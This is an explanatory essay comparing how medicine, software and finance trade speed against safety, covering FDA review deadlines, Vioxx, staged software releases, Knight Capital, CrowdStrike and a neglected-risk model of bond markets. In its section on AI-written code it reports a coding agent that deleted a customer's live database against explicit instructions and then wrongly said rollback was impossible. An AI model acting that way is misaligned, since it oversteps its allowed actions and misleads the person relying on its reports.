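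Harms that look like common illnesses are hard to find for a different reason. Suppose 1% of a drug's users would have a heart attack each year without it, and the drug raises that to 1.5%. Among a million users, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, but a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctors' reports help little, because a doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack. A month of medical records from 100,000 users would provide enough data, but investigators would have to check that those patients were not already sicker than others.

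### Rules written after disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety, which no law required it to test. It began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide in September, and doctors reported the first deaths in October. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

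A cheap test on animals would have prevented these deaths, so this case clearly supports checking for harm in advance. Yet in 2022 dozens of children in the Gambia died after taking cough syrups contaminated with the same chemical.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Doctors took four years to make the connection. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned the company, which withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. Companies in Japan went on selling it until September 1962. Doctors noticed the pattern because defects like these are so rare and distinctive. They might have taken much longer if thalidomide had instead caused the same number of ordinary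 miscarriages.

The FDA did not approve thalidomide for sale in those years. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application from September 1960, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and reports of nerve damage worried her. Her delay protected Americans from birth defects she did not know about when she first objected, because patients elsewhere were taking the drug in the meantime and the harm was discovered there. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended a rule that had let them start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time.

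The FDA's reviews of new medicines became slower. In the 1950s the agency approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). By the late 1980s a review took 2.6 years on average, and a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to approval.

### The 1992 deadlines

A regulator who approves a dangerous drug may face public anger, while patients who die waiting for a good one are much harder to identify. Grabowski and Wang report that several researchers blamed this imbalance for the FDA's caution. In the 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to the harm caused by waiting, and the FDA created faster approval routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

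The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 extended the push for speed to all new drugs. Companies pay a fee with each application ($573,500 in 2004), and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, it aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for *priority* drugs, those that promise a large improvement, and ten months (originally 12) for others. The FDA can still refuse a drug or ask for more evidence.

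*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the act and 9.9 months after 2012. At first the fees could pay only for reviews, not for monitoring drugs already on sale. The National Academies found that the FDA's drug centre had used its new staff largely to shorten reviews, and warned that a lack of resources could delay finding risks after approval.

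### Approvals just before the deadline

Comparing fast reviews with slow ones can mislead. The FDA hurries drugs for very sick patients, who have more medical problems anyway, and it can also move quickly when a drug raises few doubts. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard used the FDA's review deadlines to avoid this problem. Only decisions made by the deadline count towards the FDA's target, so reviewers have a reason to finish by then that has nothing to do with the drug.

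The FDA's decisions bunch together before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month. For priority drugs after 1992, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. No such peak existed before the act. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of approvals.

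Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a problem are twice as high, and a black-box warning is the strongest warning a drug's label can carry.)

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
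|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal for safety reasons** | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| **New black-box warning** | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
| **Company drops a dosage form** | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

The drugs that reached the market just before a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which damaged some patients' livers. But the estimates are imprecise because only a few drugs had serious problems.

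The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

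The corrected percentages imply about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.4 instead of about 5. The result is still statistically significant, but it would not be if the FDA had actually approved three of those 13 drugs at other times, so a dispute about a few dates and warnings matters. If the effect is real, it amounts to about nine extra problem drugs in 13 years.

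Carpenter and his later co-authors studied 337 drugs and again found that those approved near deadlines had higher odds of black-box warnings (3.27 times) and withdrawals (6.92 times). In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also had clear errors and that the study had ignored other likely causes. When they corrected both, the link was no longer significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the first study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

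A separate group at Yale (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and public safety announcements. These events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved near a deadline as for other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19–3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

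Very fast reviews are thus not the ones that go wrong most often. One explanation is that reviewers who still have doubts at the deadline settle them too quickly. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that discussions of warnings and labels, which come last, suffer most. Another is that reviews of easy drugs finish early, while difficult drugs are still waiting when the deadline approaches. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline only with those approved just after it would help to separate these explanations, because the later drugs should be at least as difficult. Rushed decisions are a plausible cause, but the evidence does not settle how large their effect is.

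### Did shorter reviews cause more harm overall?

In *The risk we bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson measured review speed directly. She studied reports of serious reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for how many people used each drug and how sick they were. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to 310 drugs in the drugs' first two years, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government agency that helped fund the work. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths.

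Grabowski and Wang used the same FDA reports for 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. They found no significant link between review time and reported harm when they assumed that each extra month of review matters less than the one before. When they assumed that every month has the same effect, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths a year per drug. They preferred the first version because a few drugs had extremely long reviews. Their study had fewer drugs from before the 1992 act, so review times varied less, and its result doesn't rule out an effect like Olson's.

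They did find that if a drug had already been on sale in another country for 12 months, Americans reported about 20 fewer serious reactions to it each year. The average was 60. Olson also found more reactions when drugs reached the United States sooner after their first launch elsewhere.

This makes sense, because a longer review does not in itself give anyone more experience of the drug. Reviewers can read the trial results more carefully, but they cannot find a side effect that never appeared in the trials. Extra time helps reveal hidden side effects mainly if trials are still running or people elsewhere are using the drug. Before the mid-1990s, companies launched most new drugs in Europe and other countries first, so Americans often benefited from other people's exposure. Faster American reviews help patients get drugs sooner, but also mean that more of what is learned about a drug's safety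 comes from those patients' exposure to it.

Simple comparisons over time give mixed results. FDAnews reports a 2014 study which found that 21.2% of drugs approved before the 1992 act later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 26.7% of drugs approved afterwards. Part of that rise could be because the regulator had become more willing to issue warnings. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* found no change between 1990 and 2009 in the share of drugs later withdrawn, which was 4.2% overall. But withdrawals are too rare for small changes to be detected reliably. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 1,900 drugs in each group, and the FDA approved only 1,355 new products between 1980 and 2022.

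Besides reviewing evidence faster, the FDA can speed up a drug's approval by accepting less of it. Under *accelerated approval*, a cancer drug can qualify by delaying tumour growth, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval as among other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action, half of them within about two years. Most of these actions added precautions to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

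More harm from a drug does not always mean approving it was a mistake. The FDA reviewed Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, in less than five months in 1998. It knew the drug could cause heart failure and put a black-box warning on the first label. For many patients the benefit was worth the risk.

### Vioxx

Vioxx shows how much time can pass after a warning. Merck applied to sell the painkiller in November 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 1999, just within the six-month deadline. It was attractive because it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers.

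Merck was already comparing Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The results arrived in March 2000, ten months after approval. Twenty patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance in only about one in 650 trials.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected its users. The trial had no placebo group, so this was possible, but naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The published article reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, and the journal's editors did not publicly criticise the omission until December 2005.

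The FDA added information about heart risks to Vioxx's label in April 2002. A second trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval and four and a half years after the first trial's results.

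David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused heart attacks and similar events in 88,000 to 139,000 people in the United States, and that 30 to 40% of them had probably died, which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. The estimate is uncertain because it applies the risks found in studies to everyone who took the drug, but even a tenth as many deaths would be a major disaster.

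Most of the delay came after the warning, so the speed of approval does not explain it. But a slower review might have helped by accident. Before 1992, reviews of priority drugs took 29 months on average. At that pace, the FDA would have decided on Vioxx in about April 2001, a year after the naproxen trial. It might still have approved the drug, since it had the same evidence when it left Vioxx on sale for years, but perhaps for fewer patients.

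Other companies released related painkillers without waiting to learn whether Vioxx was safe. Celebrex reached the market a few months before Vioxx, and Bextra followed in 2001. The economists Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette found in 2004 that the median time between the first drug of a new type and its first rival had fallen from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. In the Yale study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Rivals therefore often arrive before anyone has discovered the first drug's faults. But a drug's molecule never changes, so a late discovery can still protect its users for decades, and may also apply to similar drugs. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in 2005, partly because of its heart risks.

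In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and order studies after approval. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among drugs that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. When they included all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, they found no significant change in timing. Monitoring may have become faster, but the evidence is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

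### What slow approval costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against caution in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade or so before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless, and estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines. Part of the fall may have had other causes, because fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. He also valued drugs by what people were willing to pay, which is a poor guide when neither patients nor doctors know whether a drug works.

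Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs under the 1992 act had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper bound for the loss from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years, which assumes that the act caused every withdrawal and that those drugs helped nobody.

The researchers calculated the years of life gained by converting an estimated economic gain of $18 billion to $31 billion, apparently at $100,000 a year, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. But $11 billion to $13 billion of that gain went to drug companies. The patients' share was $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 years at the same rate. The upper limit of 56,000 years lost also looks too low. If Vioxx killed 26,000 people, the lower end of Graham's range, and each lost only five years, their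 deaths alone account for 130,000 lost years. The act may not have caused all of this loss, but the comparison no longer clearly favours faster approval.

Olson's 310 drugs averaged 57 reported deaths each in their first two years, so an 11% increase is about six deaths per drug. If those reports were complete, a ten-month delay would save lives on balance only if the drug saved fewer than about seven lives a year. If doctors report only one death in ten, the threshold rises to about 70. The first effective treatment for a deadly disease easily exceeds both thresholds, while a new painkiller that works no better than existing ones may fall below both. This supports priority review, provided the FDA reserves it for drugs likely to save many lives.

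### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced national priority vouchers, which were meant to shorten drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by meeting a major medical need, but also by being affordable or made in the United States. Affordability and place of manufacture have little to do with how many lives a faster review would save.

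Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that reviews this short had no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacked the resources to do them properly. The 1992 act had funded more reviewers when it set deadlines. In 2025, by contrast, the FDA's drug centre had recently lost nearly 20% of its staff, AP reported. Critics also told Axios that the selection process was opaque and that political appointees were driving it (*FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence*, 2026).

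Reviewers sometimes resisted the deadlines. Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026) reports that they postponed decisions on two drugs because of concerns about safety and effectiveness, including the death of a patient taking one of them.

According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers by November 2026 and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The vouchers didn't account for all of the speed, since at least one cancer drug took about as long as similar drugs do under older rules. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May. Reuters reported that it had shelved the programme, though the health department says the programme is continuing.

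Nobody can yet tell whether these approvals let more harm through. The drugs have been on sale for about a year at most, and safety problems usually take longer to appear. There are also only twelve drugs. At the rate in the Yale study, about four of them would have a safety event within ten years, but chance alone could easily make the number one or seven. The FDA could learn more by following these drugs' users through medical records from the first day of sale.

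### Medicines in four figures

| Measure | Medicines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation interval** | About 10 years in the 1970s, about 1 year by the late 1990s | Median time from the first drug of a new type to its first rival; each drug itself stays the same |
| **First use to first clear warning** | 1 month to about 4 years | Elixir Sulfanilamide: 1 month; Vioxx: 10 months; thalidomide: 4 years; median for new drugs in 2001–10 that had a safety event: 4.2 years |
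| **Warning to fix in general use** | 2 weeks to 4.5 years | Thalidomide: 2 weeks in West Germany, 10 months in Japan; Vioxx: 4.5 years |
| **Worst single failure** | Perhaps 26,000 to 56,000 deaths | Vioxx in the United States, 1999–2004, from Graham's estimate |

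## Software: do frequent changes make systems less reliable?

A medicine's molecule stays the same for as long as people take it, but engineers may change a website many times a day. At Facebook between 2008 and 2014, the average engineer released 3.5 updates a week, and by 2014 the company had thousands of engineers. Such a site would hardly work if changes always came too fast for engineers to learn from them. Software companies provide the strongest evidence that speed and reliability can go together, though their methods have sometimes failed badly.

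### Why small releases can be safer

*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how both companies released each small change as soon as its author had tested it. The median update added or changed 33 lines of code at Facebook and 57 at OANDA, a currency trading company with about 80 developers.

If each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a release that combines 100 changes has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Engineers then have to search all 100 changes, and perhaps also the 4,950 pairs of changes that could interfere with each other. Releasing the changes one at a time leaves the average number of faults the same, but when something breaks, engineers can check the latest change first, while its author still remembers it.

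OANDA could compare the two approaches because it also supplied its trading software to several large banks, which did not allow continuous updates. Each release to a bank contained thousands of changes. When a release failed, engineers had much more trouble finding the cause, and they were by then working on software several generations newer. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers but did not seem critical went unfixed for many months.

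Companies also limit how many people a new fault can reach. In a *staged release*, engineers give the new version to a small group first, perhaps 1% of users, and expand the group only if nothing goes wrong. Automatic monitoring compares its errors and speed with the old version's. If the new version does worse, engineers can restore the old one (a *rollback*) and investigate afterwards. This is close to Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses.

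Like a drug trial, a release to a small group mainly catches common faults. Engineers will probably find rare faults only after everyone has the new version, so they still need a way to fix them quickly.

### Google's error budget

Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep a service running want fewer risky changes. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company resolves this conflict by having both groups agree on how reliable the service should be. The failures this target allows are the *error budget*. Developers can keep releasing until failures use up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability.

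A target of 99.9% availability allows the service to fail for 0.1% of the time. In 30 days there are 43,200 minutes, so the budget is about 43 minutes. A faulty release that takes the whole service down for 30 minutes uses about 70% of it. If the same release reaches only 1% of users, it uses 0.7%, so developers who want to release often have a good reason to do it in stages. (Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.)

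The reliability target depends on the consequences of failure. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business software, because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more. Perfect reliability would also be wasted on most users, because their own internet connections typically fail on 0.01% to 1% of requests.

An error budget works best when failures are brief and do similar amounts of harm. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both could count as one failed request, but Google would consider shutting the service down to stop the second. Using one also means assuming that the service will recover. An error budget makes little sense for the systems that Leveson studied, where a few minutes of failure can kill people.

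### The record at Facebook

Savor and colleagues had data on more than a million code changes at Facebook and over 4,750 recorded failures. From 2008 to 2014 the number of developers grew about twentyfold and the amount of code about fiftyfold, while each developer's output stayed roughly constant.

They plotted each month's failures against its number of releases. In their trend lines, 1,000 more releases a month went with about 0.4 more critical failures, 1.3 more medium-priority failures and 6 more low-priority failures. They describe the number of critical failures as almost constant. Since releases increased greatly, the chance that a given release would cause a critical failure must have fallen.

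This is good evidence that a company can release far more often without a matching rise in serious failures, but it does not show that frequent releases kept failures from rising. About 5% of Facebook's engineers worked on tools for testing and releasing code, and there was no similar company with slow releases to compare Facebook with. Several of the researchers worked for Facebook or OANDA. OANDA kept no proper record of failures, so the result comes from Facebook alone.

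Facebook avoided only part of the trade-off. Between January 2009 and July 2010, its developers' output rose sharply, and so did the number of urgent fixes. The company then improved quality but lost some productivity in doing so.

After several successful years, OANDA released faulty software that lost it a significant amount of money within seconds. An automated test had found the bug, but the tests raised so many false alarms that people ignored the result, much as pilots had ignored early ground-proximity alarms. Senior managers wanted more layers of approval and a separate testing team, but the engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and to consider the results before every release.

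### Firefox moves to six-week releases

The web browser Firefox allows a comparison of slow and fast release schedules within one product. Until March 2011 its maker, Mozilla, released a major version about once a year, with small updates in between. It then switched to a major version every six weeks. Under the new schedule, each version went through three groups of testers, of roughly 100,000, one million and ten million people, before reaching more than 100 million users. Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases would improve quality and bring users new features sooner.

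*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared the last two major versions of Firefox before its switch to faster releases with the first five after it. It found no significant difference in bugs reported per day after release, or in crashes per day. But when the newer versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user started the browser. The researchers could not tell whether this came from weaker testing or from one or two unusually bad bugs.

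The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6. The true fall may be smaller, because the researchers counted only bugs that developers had already fixed. The first six-week version was less than a year old when they published, so the data could not yet include its slowest repairs. Developers also fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, apparently because they could not keep up with the increased number of reports from testers.

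Users adopted new versions faster too. Firefox 4 took nine weeks after its release to account for half of all crash reports, while Firefox 7 took only four. Adding a typical six-day repair gives about five weeks from a bug report until half of users have the fix, which is nearly as long as the time between versions. A fix usually remained useful, though, because most of Firefox's roughly 4.7 million lines of code stayed the same from one version to the next. The delay would be a serious problem if each version were a new design.

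Almost 20% of Firefox users stayed on an outdated version for a long time. Many were companies that had no time to check a new version every six weeks, and Mozilla began offering them a slower release schedule. Browser makers, unlike website owners, can't fix a fault for everyone at once, because users have to install the update.

### The DORA surveys

DORA, a research group at Google, has surveyed software professionals every year for more than a decade. It asks how often their teams release software, how long changes take to reach users, what share of changes fail and need repair, and how quickly the teams recover. In 2024 it sorted the answers into four groups.

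| Group | Releases | Changes that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elite** | Whenever the team wants, often several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| **High** | Once a day to once a week | 20% | Under a day |
| **Medium** | Once a week to once a month | 10% | Under a day |
| **Low** | Once a month to once every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams had the lowest failure rate and the slowest had the highest. But among the teams in between, those that released more often had twice the failure rate of those that released less often. Teams can therefore be both fast and reliable, but releasing more often does not automatically make them more reliable.

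A low failure rate per change can still mean many failures. A team that makes 500 releases a year and fails in 5% of them has 25 failures, while a team that makes four releases and fails in 40% of them has fewer than two. But if the first team recovers from each failure within an hour, it spends at most 25 hours a year recovering. If the second takes between a week and a month each time, it spends between 11 and 48 days. Elite teams therefore benefit more from recovering quickly than from having a low failure rate.

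The surveys are weaker evidence than the size of these gaps suggests. People report on their own teams, and may forget failures or not know about them. Good management and modern software can probably make a company both release faster and fail less often. DORA also sorted teams into groups using these same answers, which partly explains the differences between the groups. In 2025 it replaced the four groups with seven types of team, based on broader measures such as burnout and friction at work, according to the analyst firm RedMonk.

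### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It had written new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that started on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, describes what went wrong.

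The new code replaced an old trading function that Knight had not used since 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter this function used to track when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. The resulting fault was harmless as long as the function stayed off, but the new code reused the old function's switch.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, because no orders would use the switch until the programme began. A staged release can reveal a fault only if people use the new feature during each stage.

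From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff tried to roll back the update by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old function, and incoming orders now switched it on there too. Rollback is safe only if the earlier version still works in the current conditions. Knight needed to disconnect the system from the market, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

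Knight accumulated the unwanted shares in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when it exceeded that limit. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in about a second. No human could have reacted in time, but an automatic stop would have halted trading without anyone knowing the cause.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to learn. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Its 2012 failure lasted about as long as a month's error budget at 99.9% availability, so the length of a failure may be a poor measure of the damage it causes.

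### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. The company releases new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. But until July 2024, CrowdStrike sent another kind of update without these stages. These updates are small files that specify which signs of an attack the program should look for, and CrowdStrike wanted them to reach customers quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

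The fault had been in CrowdStrike's program since 28 February 2024. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the program was written to receive 21 values, but another part supplied only 20. The tests and the first four update files accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the files released on 19 July required a specific value. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

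CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected 8.5 million computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran essential services, including those of airlines.

A rollback helps only if the damaged system can still receive it. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reports that many of the others crashed before they could download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software to come back online.

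If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the crashes, the company introduced staged releases for these files too, and let customers decide when to accept them. It had trusted the file partly because earlier ones had caused no trouble, although none of them had used the faulty part of the program. It had also treated the files as settings rather than code. Facebook had similar trouble with changes to settings, some of which looked reasonable to one group of engineers but had bad effects elsewhere.

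### More code from AI

By the second quarter of 2026, AI models had written more than half of the code that developers accepted into their products, according to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026). The data come from a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work.

DORA initially found slightly worse results with AI. In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and 7.2% less stability (figures reproduced in DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*). DORA suspected that AI had made it easy to write large changes, which undermine the main advantage of frequent releases.

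The next year, the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Teams that used more AI now delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable. The report suggests that teams had adapted to the speed before their systems could handle it safely. DORA changed its measures between the two years, so the direction of the results is more reliable than any comparison of their size.

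In May 2026 DORA published a report on the financial returns from AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, DORA's model assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. AI also increases the number of changes. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200, its failures rise from five to 12, and it would have to recover from each one 2.4 times as fast to keep the total disruption the same.

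A company's rate of code changes can realistically double. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded by changing its testing and monitoring and adding capacity for rollbacks.

*AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* gives a far higher estimate, reporting that incidents per accepted change rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI use. One change can be linked to several incidents, and some incidents have nothing to do with a change, so this does not mean that a typical change became more than three times as likely to fail. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering* found that failure rates at many companies had become more erratic, moving by as much as three percentage points, compared with an industry benchmark of 4%. It concluded that AI had amplified this problem but had not created it. The evidence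 supports some loss of stability but is not enough to give a precise figure.

DX also found that code had become easier to maintain, but engineers had become less confident about changing it. Small releases are easy to repair partly because their authors remember what they changed. If an AI model wrote the change and an engineer only glanced at it, there may be nobody who understands it when it fails.

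AI agents can also cause outages by acting directly on live systems. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to make any changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones, which did not depend on the agent behaving better.

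### A race to repair PHP

Engineers usually have time to release a repair gradually, but not when someone is trying to exploit the fault. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models.

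Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. AI may shorten that work from days to hours. Meanwhile, the owners of millions of websites each have to install the fix or rely on a hosting company to do it. Releasing it to 1% of them first would leave the rest exposed, so the usual argument for a staged release is much weaker.

News of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Like grounding an aircraft, this reduced the danger while engineers worked on the fixes, but it also reduced the service. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found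 no reports of large-scale attacks. The quick response probably helped, though five days is too short to show that most sites were safe.

### Software in four figures

| Measure | Software | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation interval** | Less than a day to 6 weeks | Facebook: many small releases a day; Firefox: a major version every 6 weeks since 2011, compared with about a year before |
| **First use to first clear warning** | 5 days to 5 months | Knight Capital: 5 days after it began installing the new code, though the old fault dated from 2005; CrowdStrike: nearly 5 months after the faulty program's release |
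| **Warning to fix in general use** | About 10 days to 5 weeks | CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw the file, 10 days to restore about 99% of computers; Firefox: 6 days for a typical repair, then about 4 weeks to reach half of users |
| **Worst single failure** | 8.5 million computers disabled | CrowdStrike, 2024; deaths from software in aircraft, such as the 737 MAX, count under aviation |

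## Finance: what happens when early success hides the danger?

Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage within an hour, so the problem was quickly obvious. Some financial products, however, make money for years before anyone notices that they are dangerous. For example, a bond backed by home loans may pay well while house prices rise and reveal its faults only when prices fall.

Selling more of these bonds makes the eventual losses larger but doesn't reveal the fault any sooner, because a single nationwide fall in prices would hit them all. If such a fall happens about once in 50 years, there is an 82% chance of going ten years without one, however many bonds banks have sold.

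### How a neglected risk grows

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, modeled how early success that hides danger can end in a crisis. They assume that investors badly want safe investments and that people consider only the most likely outcomes.

Suppose a bank owns loans that will repay $120 million if the economy grows (an 85% chance), $90 million in a downturn (8%) and $60 million in a recession (7%). Investors want bonds that pay $1 whatever happens.

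1. If the bank considered all three outcomes, it could sell 60 million safe bonds, because the loans always repay at least $60 million.
2. Everyone overlooks the recession, so the worst outcome they imagine is $90 million. The bank sells 90 million bonds, and both sides believe that these are safe.
3. The bonds are profitable, so the bank puts its own money into more loans in order to sell more bonds. It keeps little cash.
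4. Mildly bad news raises the chance of a recession from 7% to 9%. A recession is now likelier than a downturn, so investors start to think about it, and they realise that each bond would then pay only 67 cents.
5. Investors rush to sell and buy government bonds instead. The average expected repayment is still about 97 cents, but people who insist on safety now value the bonds a third lower than before. The bank would gladly buy them back for more than that, but it has no cash.

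If the bank had sold only 60 million bonds, the same news would have done no harm. Gennaioli and colleagues also show that even banks that see the risk may sell as many bonds as they can if this is more profitable than keeping cash to buy cheaply in a crash.

The model assumes that investors care only about the worst outcome they can think of, which exaggerates their caution, though its creators report similar results with less extreme preferences. It fits the timing of the 2007 crisis fairly well. Bad news about housing had arrived for months without causing much disturbance. The panic began in July and August, when investors discovered that bonds with the top rating, AAA, could lose money. *Neglected Risks*, a later paper by the same economists, explains such delays by assuming that people disregard a few pieces of bad news and then change their minds suddenly.

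### Making safe bonds from risky loans

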